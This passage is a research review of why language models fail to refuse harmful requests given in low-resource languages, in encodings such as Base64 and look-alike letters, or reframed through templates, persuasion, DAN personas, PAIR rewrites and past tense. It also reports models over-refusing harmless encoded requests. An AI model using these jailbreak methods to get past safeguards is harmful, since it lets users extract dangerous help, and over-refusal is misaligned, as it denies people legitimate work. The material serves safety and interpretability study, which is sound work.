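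Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusal in any language. Her figures support this better for Bashkir than for Tajik. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%. The normalised effect was 0.63 in Belarusian and 0.30 in English. Part of this effect could come from general damage to the model. When Wang and colleagues ablated a rejected candidate direction from an early layer of Llama, refusal fell from 99% to 55% and the model lost nearly 20 points on a science test. Ablating random directions of the same kind in Qwen would show how much of the Tajik effect is specific to refusal.

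### Four explanations

Several failures could produce these results. The first three in the table explain why a model answers a translated request. The last explains why a direction computed from a language may fail even when the model has a direction that works.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Poor comprehension | The model can't state what the request asks for |
| Harm not recognised | The model can state the request, but its activations don't separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones |
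| Refusal not triggered | The activations separate the two, and the model answers anyway |
| Filtering of the prompts used to extract the direction | Another language's direction works where the language's own direction fails |

The Bashkir results fit the last row well. Wang and colleagues decided which harmful prompts to discard by looking at the first token of the model's reply. With $R$ as the set of tokens that typically open a refusal in that language and $p_t$ as the probability of token $t$, the score is

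$$\text{refusal score} = \log \sum_{t \in R} p_t - \log \sum_{t \notin R} p_t$$

The filter drops a harmful prompt if its score is negative, meaning refusal openings have less than half of the probability. It removes very little of the English data but most of the data in a language where the model answers almost everything.

PolyRefuse has 260 harmful training prompts per language. If the filter kept exactly the prompts that Qwen refuses, and Qwen refused training prompts at the same rate as test prompts, about 196 would remain in Belarusian, 31 in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik. The method requires 128. Removing the filter would not solve the problem, because the harmful average would then consist mainly of prompts that the model answers. The typical opening of a refusal is also harder to find in a language where the model seldom refuses.

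The best evidence that the Bashkir direction is a poor estimate comes from the English direction. Ablating the English direction removed most of the few refusals left in Bashkir, so those refusals evidently depend on something close to it. Adding the English direction lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, which shows that Qwen can refuse many more requests in both languages than it normally does.

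Another possibility is that the method uses the wrong layer. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction is almost perpendicular to it. The Bashkir and English directions are most similar around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik and English directions around layers 20 to 25.

The filter also narrows what "universal" means for the languages where extraction works. Each direction comes from translated prompts that the model still tends to refuse, where translation failed as a jailbreak. The directions are parallel, but this doesn't show that successful jailbreaks have the same internal structure.

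### Whether the model understands the translation

Ivanova counts every reply that is not a refusal as compliance, so a confused or irrelevant answer in Bashkir raises the compliance rate. In Belarusian, for example, Qwen's compliance rate on harmful prompts was 24%, but the attack success rate was 16%.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested comprehension separately by checking whether models could recover the goal of a request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. The rate of harmful answers also fell from 64.3% to 52.7%, as the models failed more often to produce a usable answer but did not refuse more often.

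The decline came from requests the models had not understood. They gave harmful answers to 53.7% of those, compared with 63.8% of the same requests in English. For requests they had understood, the rate was 71.0%, compared with 67.9% in English. Poor comprehension can therefore make a model look safer than it is, but it can't explain harmful answers to requests the model understood. However, the study tested comprehension and harm in separate replies, so a model may have understood a request in one and not in the other.

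The usual check on a multilingual dataset is back-translation, which compares the original English with the text translated back into English. High similarity shows that the translation system preserved the meaning, but a chat model with 7 billion parameters may still be unable to read the translated request.

### Harm scores across 23 languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue for the third explanation in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The table shows how often each model refused.

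| Model | Harmful, 10 high-resource languages (%) | Harmful, 7 medium-resource languages (%) | Harmful, 6 low-resource languages (%) | Harmless, 6 low-resource languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |

In two languages, Qwen's refusals depended little on whether a request was harmful, which the averages don't show. It refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones in Yoruba, and 4.4% and 5.4%, respectively, in Amharic. The harm gap, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on matched harmless ones, shows this better than the refusal rate alone. Aziz and colleagues use a looser version, because their harmless requests don't match the harmful ones in topic.

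The absolute refusal rates depend on which model judges the replies. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found that Gemma refused 66.6% of harmful Yoruba requests. Wang and colleagues used WildGuard, and their figures imply a rate of 43.4%. A human check of 600 replies found that GPT-4o-mini misclassified answers as refusals more often than the reverse.

Aziz and colleagues then computed one direction from harmful and harmless prompts in the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. The direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, including several where the model refused fewer than half of the harmful requests. But harmful prompts scored lower in the low-resource languages, and restoring refusals took a stronger push along the direction. A cut-off chosen on high-resource languages often worked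 badly in other languages, especially for Qwen and Llama, but using one or two labelled examples of each kind from the new language usually improved the cut-off.

They used this to correct the models' refusals. A small classifier labels each prompt as harmful or harmless, and the system adds the direction for harmful prompts and ablates it for harmless ones. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per low-resource language, the average difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts rose from 15.3 to 42.4 points in Qwen, from 60.1 to 79.6 in Gemma and from 26.6 to 41.5 in Llama.

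The remaining failures varied by model. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that the model still answered. In Qwen, the classifier had caught 68% of such requests, and the model answered them even with the direction added. The most extreme results were Qwen's in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of the harmful requests, but 52% of all harmful requests were both flagged and answered.

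These experiments rule out a complete loss of information about harm in most of the languages, but they don't establish that the models recognise harm as such. Aziz and colleagues call their vector a harmfulness direction, but they read it at the final token and chose the layer where removing it reduced refusal most, which is the method other researchers use to find a refusal direction. A tendency to refuse that is too weak to produce a refusal could also separate the two sets of prompts. The repair is similarly ambiguous because the external classifier decides which requests the model should refuse.

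### Harmless requests that look harmful

PolyRefuse takes its harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, so a probe can tell them apart by wording alone. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) tested whether harm scores still separate harmful from harmless prompts after translation without this difference in wording. They trained one probe on English AdvBench and Alpaca prompts and another on English XSTest prompts, where harmful and harmless requests share alarming words. They then applied each probe to translations. The table shows the AUC.

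| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, AdvBench and Alpaca | Qwen2.5 7B, XSTest | Aya Expanse 8B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

Translation barely affects the probes' accuracy on the easy prompts, but on the hard ones the probes lose much of their accuracy in Telugu and Swahili and are barely better than chance in Amharic. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades, and that Aziz and colleagues missed this because their harmless prompts were too easy to tell apart from harmful ones.

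Bad translation could also explain the differences between languages, since a small translation model produced all the prompts. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations had nearly equal quality by a back-translation measure, yet the drop from easy to hard prompts in Qwen was 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The number of tokens the model needs per word explained about half of the link between a language's resources and the drop. Once the researchers controlled for both translation quality and tokens per word, the rest of the link was no longer statistically significant, but nine languages are too few to establish the cause.

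Item leakage is a more serious problem, because Balani and Panda tested each probe on translations of the English prompts they had trained it on. This may have raised the scores in French and Vietnamese more than those in Amharic. Aziz and colleagues avoided leakage by keeping training and test prompts separate, but their harmless prompts were too easy.

Balani and Panda also describe their 200 harmful XSTest prompts as safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. This is probably a mistake, because the 200 contrast prompts in XSTest are unsafe. If the prompts they used were in fact safe, the hard test doesn't measure harm.

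Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found even less transfer. They tested prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using translations corrected by native speakers and a second version of each prompt adapted to local culture. They measured how much of the English contrast between harmful and harmless prompts remained along the English direction, using the same ratio as Chowdhury and colleagues' $\rho$.

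At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models, the ratio was below 10%, and often negative, for every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. Cultural adaptation barely changed the overall direction. In each language, the contrasts for literal and adapted prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

A ratio near zero means that harmful prompts score no higher on average than harmless ones, which is hard to reconcile with the AUC values from Aziz and colleagues. Differences in the data may explain much of the conflict. Oppong and colleagues used questions from the Do-Not-Answer dataset, which may lack the stylistic cues that separate AdvBench from Alpaca in every language. They also compared all languages at a single layer, and Ivanova's results suggest that the best layer can differ by language. They analyzed only activations, so their results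 don't show whether the models refused these prompts.

### From recognising harm to refusing

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, paired each harmful prompt with a matched harmless one. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and Indian languages, using prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of the many subnetworks in a layer.

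At layer 11 of 19, the harm direction in English had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with those in the Indian languages. Some of that similarity comes from using the same 100 pairs in every language, since any accidental difference in topic within a pair remains after translation. The contrast was also weaker outside English, with a length of 22 to 25 compared with 37.4 in English. Combining these lengths with the cosine similarity gives about 53% to 60% on the measure Oppong and colleagues used, far above their results for African languages in general-purpose models.

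In the late layers, the difference between refused and answered requests was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction. Adding the harm direction once, while the model read the prompt, had no lasting effect on the output. Adding it at every step of the reply made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

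Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in all six languages and fails at a later stage. The steering result alone doesn't prove this, because strengthening a harm signal would also help if the signal had been too weak. A second intervention provides stronger evidence. Attention in the last layer was making refusal less likely, and halving its output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had answered, but only 1 of 35 harmless ones, with a small loss of fluency. Since halving the output adds no information about harm, the model must already have distinguished most of those harmful requests from the harmless ones.

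Sarvam may be an unusually favourable case, because it reasons before it replies, mostly in English, even when the request is in an Indian language. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Kompella and Mahajan ran without reasoning, showed a similar late conflict between a component that promotes refusal and attention that opposes it. It complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English.

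## Encoded requests

Encoding changes how a request is spelled while keeping its language and wording. Some encodings swap a few letters for similar ones from another alphabet, and others turn the whole text into a string that few people could read. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that such attacks work because of mismatched generalisation, in which safety training does not cover a kind of input that the model can handle.

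That explanation applies only to a model that can decode the text. If it can't, it can't detect the harmful content, and neither a refusal nor a useless answer is evidence about its safety.

### Whether the model can read the text

Small models often fail at the first step, decoding the request. Orgad and colleagues dropped a common letter-substitution cipher from their pruning experiments because none of their models could decode it. They kept Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, for the two Qwen models that could read it. Even with Base64, only about 21% of the 14B model's replies and 18% of the 32B model's scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

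*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* measured how often altered text stops a model from understanding a request. It gave five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters 300 harmful requests, each in one plain and six altered forms, and collected 10,500 replies. An automated judge compared most of the replies with the original requests. The table shows the percentage of replies in each category, excluding the few the judge could not classify.

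| Form of the request | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.9 | 76.9 | 0.3 |
| With emojis | 20.3 | 79.6 | 0.1 |
| With invisible characters | 17.2 | 82.1 | 0.7 |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9 | 76.3 | 6.3 |
| Digits in place of letters | 2.4 | 60.4 | 36.5 |
| Several changes combined | 2.4 | 62.4 | 34.5 |
| Base64 | 0.1 | 32.9 | 65.6 |

The models gave harmful answers to 343 of the plain requests. When the same requests arrived in Base64, 299 of those answers became comprehension failures and only 34 became safe responses. Mistral 7B, for example, often wrote that it had decoded the text and then produced something unrelated, such as a tomato sauce recipe in response to a request about attacking a database. Counting only harmful answers would therefore make these models look almost perfectly safe in Base64, even though most of the change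 came from failures to understand the requests.

Some of the responses counted as safe may also come from a failure to understand the request. Llama 3.1 8B gave no harmful answers to the Base64 requests and misunderstood 27% of them, so roughly 73% of its replies counted as safe. Yet Orgad and colleagues and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* both found that this model can't decode Base64. The Quad-State rules count a short refusal as safe even if nothing in it shows that the model understood the request. Llama probably refused many of these requests because of their form.

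The comprehension figures are rough. A human annotator agreed with 93% of the labels on a random sample of 100 replies, but only 60% on 25 replies chosen from the heavily altered forms. Safe responses and misunderstandings are hard to tell apart in those forms, and the annotator more often labelled a reply safe where the judge had labelled it a misunderstanding. At least four of the models ran in a compressed 4-bit format, which may have made decoding harder. Because Mistral produced 85% of the harmful answers, the averages describe its behaviour more than that of the other models.

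The evaluation included no harmless requests. It can separate refusing from misunderstanding, but it can't show whether the refusals depended on harm.

### A harm probe before and after the model learns a cipher

He et al. found that a harm probe fitted on plain text can fail on text in a cipher, then work without refitting once Llama 3.1 8B has learned to read the cipher.

The pattern held across five ciphers and four probe designs, with an AUC between 0.57 and 0.67 before the training and between 0.96 and 0.99 after it. The ciphers used different methods, including substituting letters, rearranging them and replacing them with numbers.

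He and colleagues taught the model to read the ciphers with encoded chat conversations and examples that explained each cipher. The experiment did not measure whether the model would then refuse harmful requests in those ciphers, and a probe can detect harmful requests perfectly even in a model that answers every request. He and colleagues describe their training as adversarial fine-tuning, which other researchers have used to get around a model's refusals, so the trained model may have had a clear harm signal but a weaker tendency to refuse.

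The probe also had favourable conditions. The model had 1,000 training steps to become fluent in each cipher, and the probe looked for biological threats, which have a distinctive vocabulary. A model that can only just decode a text might form a weaker signal. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, the direction fitted on plain requests was much worse at separating unseen encoded ones. But it came from a small set of requests covering many types of harm, so the two results differ in more than the model's fluency in the encoding.

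### Harm gaps under look-alike letters

To find out whether refusals still depend on harm, researchers have to encode harmless requests too. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* encoded 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Tülu 3 8B, which has a published training process and starts from the Llama 3.1 base weights. The main encoding replaced some letters with look-alikes from another alphabet. The table gives refusal rates as percentages and the harm gap as a fraction.

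| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Plain: gap | Look-alikes: harmful | Look-alikes: harmless | Look-alikes: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | +0.82 | 99 | 99 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | +0.81 | 91 | 30 | +0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | +0.79 | 93 | 48 | +0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | +0.37 | 91 | 63 | +0.28 |

Llama refused a larger share of the harmful requests after encoding, so it would score as slightly safer on a benchmark of only harmful requests. But it refused harmless requests just as often, so its refusals no longer depended on harm. Qwen kept most of its harm gap. The fall in Mistral's gap was small enough to be sampling noise.

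Look-alike letters hardly worked as a jailbreak here. Llama and Mistral refused more of the harmful requests, and the other two models' refusal rates fell by at most 2 percentage points. The letters made the models treat harmful and harmless requests more alike, mainly because the models refused more of the harmless ones.

Poor comprehension doesn't explain this. When asked to decode and restate the requests, the models succeeded on 88% to 98% of the harmful ones, and all but Tülu did almost equally well on the harmless ones. Tülu decoded 78% of the harmless requests and 88% of the harmful ones, a difference too small to account for its refusals. As with the tests of translated requests, though, decoding a request when asked is a separate task from responding to it.

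### Separating the template from the characters

The encoded requests differed from the plain ones in two ways. Their letters had changed, and they came inside a template, a short introduction telling the model that the text was encoded. The researchers therefore added a third condition, in which the same template surrounded ordinary, unaltered text. Writing $\Delta$ for the harm gap, the total loss splits into two parts:

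$$\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{encoded}} = \underbrace{\big(\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{template}}\big)}_{\text{loss from the template}} + \underbrace{\big(\Delta_{\text{template}} - \Delta_{\text{encoded}}\big)}_{\text{loss from the characters}}$$

For Llama, the gap was +0.83 for plain requests, +0.16 with the template alone and −0.01 with both the template and the look-alike letters. Of the total drop of 0.84, the template accounts for 0.67 and the look-alike letters for 0.17. These figures come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from those above.

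| Model | Gap, plain | Gap, template only | Gap, template and look-alikes | Loss from the template | Loss from the characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

With the template alone, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests, up from 10%, although every word was in readable English. So most of its loss can't come from an encoding that hides the content. The template had little effect on Qwen, and nearly all of Qwen's loss came from the characters. An experimenter who compared only plain and encoded requests would have attributed both losses to the encoding.

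The split depends on the order in which the two changes are made. The researchers measured the effect of the characters only inside the template, where Llama's gap was already down to 0.16, so the characters had little left to remove. Look-alike letters without a template might have caused a large loss of their own, but testing that would require a fourth condition. The template-only condition is also slightly odd because the introduction describes plain text as encoded, and some refusals might be a reaction to that mismatch.

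### A second encoding with a different effect

The researchers also tested an encoding that replaces ordinary letters with the bold letters used in mathematical notation. Llama, Qwen and Tülu could all read it. The next table shows refusal percentages and harm gaps for both encodings, again from a separate run.

| Model | Look-alikes: harmful | Look-alikes: harmless | Look-alikes: gap | Bold letters: harmful | Bold letters: harmless | Bold letters: gap |
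|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99 | 99 | 0.00 | 59 | 41 | +0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 33 | +0.59 | 86 | 9 | +0.77 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 93 | 51 | +0.42 | 44 | 6 | +0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 91 | 66 | +0.25 | 100 | 100 | could not read it |

Llama's harm gap did not disappear completely again with bold letters, so its total loss depends on the encoding as well as the model. Mistral refused all requests in bold letters, harmful or harmless, because it could not read any of them.

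Tülu's harm gap was nearly the same for both encodings, but only the bold letters acted like a jailbreak. With bold letters, Tülu stopped refusing more than half of the harmful requests and refused few harmless ones. It still refused most harmful requests written with look-alikes, but it also began refusing about half of the harmless ones. This difference is visible only when the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests are reported separately.

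Even then, fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more harmful answers. The researchers did not report how often attacks succeeded, because the judge they had planned to use flagged 61% to 70% of replies to plain harmless requests as jailbreaks.

Their refusal judge had a different weakness. In a test of 1,500 replies that only repeated the encoded text, it counted every one as a refusal. The researchers therefore excluded any result that changed too much when they left out such replies. Of the seven encodings they tried, only look-alikes and bold letters were readable and passed this check on more than one model. The check rejected results with large harm gaps slightly more often, so the remaining results may exaggerate how much encoding reduces the gap.

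### More training without a smaller shortfall

Tülu's developers released the model at three stages of its training, all starting from the same base weights. The model first learns to imitate example answers, then learns to prefer some answers over others, and finally is rewarded for answers that a program can check. The researchers tested each stage on plain requests and on requests written with look-alike letters.

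| Stage | Plain: harmless refused (%) | Plain: gap | Look-alikes: harmless refused (%) | Look-alikes: gap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 45 | +0.55 | 79 | +0.20 | 0.35 |
| Preferences | 17 | +0.79 | 61 | +0.29 | 0.50 |
| Checkable rewards | 16 | +0.80 | 48 | +0.46 | 0.34 |

From the first stage to the last, the harm gap grew by 0.25 for plain requests and by 0.26 for encoded ones. Training increased the gap for encoded requests, but by about as much as for plain ones, so the shortfall between them barely changed.

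The improvement came mainly from fewer refusals of harmless requests. Refusals of harmful encoded requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A benchmark of only harmful requests would have shown no improvement or a slight decline. These results cover one published training process, and other kinds of safety training might reduce the shortfall.

### When recognition appears during a reply

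A model may be able to read some encodings only as it writes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced one such case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The prompt hid a dangerous word among innocent ones, then asked the model to work out the word and explain how to make what it named. Haiku wrote the word and started to give instructions. It refused only when it began a new sentence.

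The team used circuit tracing, a method that approximates a model's computation with interpretable features and maps how those features contribute to each output token. Separate pathways supplied the parts of the hidden word, and the parts came together only in the output. Before writing the word, the model had no single representation of it that could have triggered a refusal. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes part of the remaining delay to features that promote grammatical, consistent text. These features kept the sentence going after the word had appeared.

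A probe that read Haiku's activations at the end of this prompt could find little sign of harm, even though the model recognised the harm a few words later. Asking the model to decode the text wouldn't reveal this delay, because the model could write the word out first. So a model can pass a comprehension test without having understood the request by the end of the prompt.

The case study covers only one prompt on one model. A preliminary follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined a hidden-word prompt that failed as a jailbreak, and found that the model also refused a harmless version. The model may have been responding to the puzzle-like form, much as Llama refused harmless text inside the template.

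Chua and colleagues found a partly similar sequence with CodeAttack, which presents a harmful request as a programming task. While the model read the prompt, its activations were low along both the harmfulness and refusal directions, close to those for harmless prompts. During the reply, they rose to moderate values, between those for harmless prompts and those for ordinary harmful replies.

The model might have pieced the request together as it wrote the code, or replies written in code might have moderate values whatever their purpose. Testing harmless requests in the same code form would help decide between these explanations.

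### Whether harm information is degraded or unused

A model can have a harm gap of zero and still represent harmful and harmless requests differently. In the toy model from the first section, a plain harmful request was at (4, 4), a harmless one was at (0, 0), and the model refused whenever the refusal value, the second number, was above 2. Suppose a template adds 3 to every refusal value. The requests move to (4, 7) and (0, 3), and the model now refuses both, so the harm gap is zero. But the harm values haven't changed, and the refusal values are still 4 apart.

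Several internal changes could therefore explain the results for encoded requests. The harm information may be degraded, or it may be intact but no longer affect refusal. A general push towards refusal may mask the information's effect, as in the example. The information may also arrive late, as it did for Haiku.

The withdrawn probe in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* could not show whether information was degraded or unused. According to the paper, settling the question would take more requests and a causal test.

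Such a test could pair every encoded request with its plain version and change one component of the activation at a time. With $\hat{h}$ as a unit-length harmfulness direction fitted on other requests, the first intervention gives the encoded request the harm value of its plain version:

$$x'_{\text{encoded}} = x_{\text{encoded}} + \hat{h}\,\hat{h}^{\top}\big(x_{\text{plain}} - x_{\text{encoded}}\big)$$

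The second intervention subtracts the same amount along the refusal direction from every encoded request, harmful or harmless. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is true.

| Explanation | Harm signal at the end of the request | Effect of copying the plain harm value | Effect of subtracting refusal equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | Weak, and still weak during the reply | Harm gap recovers | Gap stays small |
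| Present but unused | As strong as in plain text | No change | Gap stays small |
| Masked by a general push to refuse | As strong as in plain text | No change | Harm gap recovers |
| Late | Weak, then strong once the reply has spelled out the request | Harm gap recovers | Gap stays small |

In the toy example, subtracting 3 returns the refusal values to 4 and 0, so the model again refuses only the harmful request. If the model had not used the harm information, both requests might have had a refusal value of 3. Subtracting 3 would then have brought both values to 0, and the model would have answered both requests.

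Real models may combine these effects. Llama refused 99% of all requests written in look-alike letters, so copying harm values could hardly change its behaviour without first reducing the general push to refuse. Tülu with bold letters would be an easier case to start with. It could read all the requests and refused 44% of the harmful ones and 6% of the harmless ones, so an intervention could raise or lower the refusal rate for harmful requests.

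The test would also need more data than the existing studies used. By a standard approximation, the 95% margin of error for an AUC of 0.70 is about ±0.07 with 100 requests of each kind and about ±0.02 with 1,000 of each. Every request should end with the same unencoded token, and random directions would again serve as a control.

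## Reframed requests

Users reframe a harmful request by changing its context or wording. The request stays readable, so the model doesn't have to translate or decode it. A wrapper keeps the original request word for word and surrounds it with a role, a story or a set of rules. A rewrite expresses the request in new words, for example as a persuasive argument.

The difference between wrapping a request and rewriting it matters when researchers measure harm recognition. A wrapped request still contains every alarming word of the plain one, and those words alone could keep a harm score high. A rewrite may remove those words, but it may also change what the user is asking for.

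### Harmfulness scores of successful jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues computed harmfulness and refusal scores by comparing a request's activations with the averages for known groups of requests. They applied these scores to templates, which put the request inside a ready-made role or scenario; persuasion, which rewrote it using techniques that people use to convince each other; and the kind of optimised suffix that Arditi and colleagues had studied.

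Templates and suffixes generally pushed the refusal score below zero, where accepted requests lie, but in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high. Those cases match the reframed request in the toy model, which kept its harm value but lost its refusal value. Some persuasion prompts had negative harmfulness scores, so they were closer to harmless requests than to harmful ones. In the toy model, they would be closer to the encoded request, which lost both values.

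### Latent Guard as a test of recognition

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness score to build a detector, Latent Guard, which flags a prompt whenever the score is positive. They ran it on prompts that had already jailbroken each model, so its detection rate is the share of successful jailbreaks that still score as harmful based on the model's own activations. The table also gives results for Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. All figures are percentages of prompts flagged as harmful.

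| Model that answered the prompts | Detector | Suffixes | Persuasion | Templates | Plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
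| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 59.4 |

The claim that jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still recognises harm therefore holds only for some methods and models. It holds for suffixes on all three models and for templates on the two Llama models, but for only about half of the template prompts on Qwen2. It fails for most of the persuasion prompts on Llama 2.

Qwen2's low rate for templates may be mostly due to Latent Guard's score, or its cut-off at zero, working poorly for this model, rather than to the templates. Latent Guard also missed 45% of the plain harmful requests that Qwen2 answered. The harm was still detectable in the text, since Llama Guard flagged 91.4% of the same template prompts. Each model has its own set of successful jailbreaks, so the rates can't be used to rank the models.

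The rates of 100% are also hard to interpret, because the test included no harmless requests inside the same templates. Its harmless examples were plain XSTest questions that the models had refused, and Latent Guard classified 78.5% to 100% of them correctly. But a jailbreak template can look harmful on its own, such as the one that tells the model to swear and lie. A positive score could reflect the template and not the request inside it.

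On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, Llama 2's version of Latent Guard flagged 72.7% of the unsafe messages and 64.7% of the safe ones. A score that rates most unfamiliar text as harmful would also flag most templates. But this version missed more than half of the persuasion prompts, so it doesn't flag most text of every kind.

Qwen2 and Llama 3 had the opposite problem, flagging only about a third of the unsafe ToxicChat messages. Zhao and colleagues attribute such failures to the narrow set of examples used to compute the harmful average. On an OpenAI moderation dataset, Qwen2's version detected 21.5% of the harmful sexual content. Adding 50 examples of that category to the harmful average raised the detection rate to 94.1%.

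A low detection rate for persuasion could have the same cause. Researchers could check by adding persuasive harmful requests to the harmful average and equally persuasive harmless ones to the harmless average, then testing the detector on new prompts of both kinds.

### Why a persuasive rewrite can lower the harm score

A persuasive rewrite may lower a request's harmfulness score by misleading the model, but also by making the request less harmful. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples starts as a demand for a plan to break into a government database. The persuasive version presents a hypothetical exercise that emphasises preventing such attacks, so a lower score for it could be partly correct.

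Another possible explanation is the position of the harmful words. The harmfulness score is taken at the last token of the instruction. The template example ends with the original request, so the score is taken right after the harmful words. The persuasive example ends with a promise that the discussion is purely educational, so the score is taken at the end of a reassuring sentence, even if the model represented the harm clearly a few words earlier.

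Two changes to the experiment would help separate these explanations. Human raters could judge whether each rewrite is still a request for the same harmful help, and the researchers could drop the ones that aren't. The researchers could also end every prompt with the same neutral sentence, or move the reassurance to the beginning. If persuasive prompts still scored as harmless with both changes, neither a change of meaning nor the final words could easily explain the result.

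### A persona and a rewrite in Llama 3.1

Chua and colleagues found a similar contrast in newer models. One attack they used, DAN, gives the model a persona that ignores its usual rules. Another, PAIR, has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly until the target answers. They measured how far successful jailbreaks lay along the harmfulness and refusal directions taken from prompts.

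At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are well separated, prompts using the DAN persona scored high on harmfulness and low on refusal. Prompts from PAIR, a rewriting attack, had a negative harmfulness value and a raised refusal value. The DAN prompts thus resemble Zhao and colleagues' templates, and the PAIR prompts resemble their persuasion prompts.

PAIR's prompts succeeded even though their refusal value at layer 27 was raised. This is puzzling, because if the direction at that layer controlled refusal, the model should have refused. The decision may depend on an earlier layer. In the slightly older Llama 3 8B, Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction had its greatest effect at layer 11. The result also conflicts with Chua and colleagues' own summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt.

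The researchers suggest that PAIR's rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded text, which would explain why they score as less harmful than ordinary harmless prompts. The harmfulness value is negative in nearly all layers, most strongly in layers 0 to 4 and 28 to 32. The first few layers have done little processing of the request as a whole, so the strong effect there suggests that part of the effect comes from the wording, or even the identity of the last token.

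The results for Qwen2.5 7B are less clear. In one analysis, Chua and colleagues describe its PAIR prompts as having moderate to high values along both directions. In another, they describe them as having negative harmfulness values, as in Llama. DAN prompts lie closer to plain harmful prompts than PAIR prompts do.

### A change of tense

A model that refuses to explain how to do something harmful may answer after a small rewrite, such as asking how people did it in the past. *ASGuard* (2025) looked for the cause in Llama 3.1's attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer and add their outputs to the residual stream.

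The researchers identified a set of heads tied to this vulnerability. A linear probe trained on these heads' activations could distinguish past-tense from present-tense prompts. They propose that the heads mark a past-tense request as a historical question, which prevents the usual refusal. They conclude that the model still recognises the harm and that only refusal fails.

The tense probe supports the first part of this account better than the last. It shows that the heads carry information about tense, but it doesn't measure whether the model represents a past-tense request as harmful. The model might treat a historical question as less harmful, which would also lead it to answer. The researchers describe harmfulness, refusal and tense as deeply entangled. They found that intervening only on the heads most responsive to tense worked less well than intervening on the whole set.

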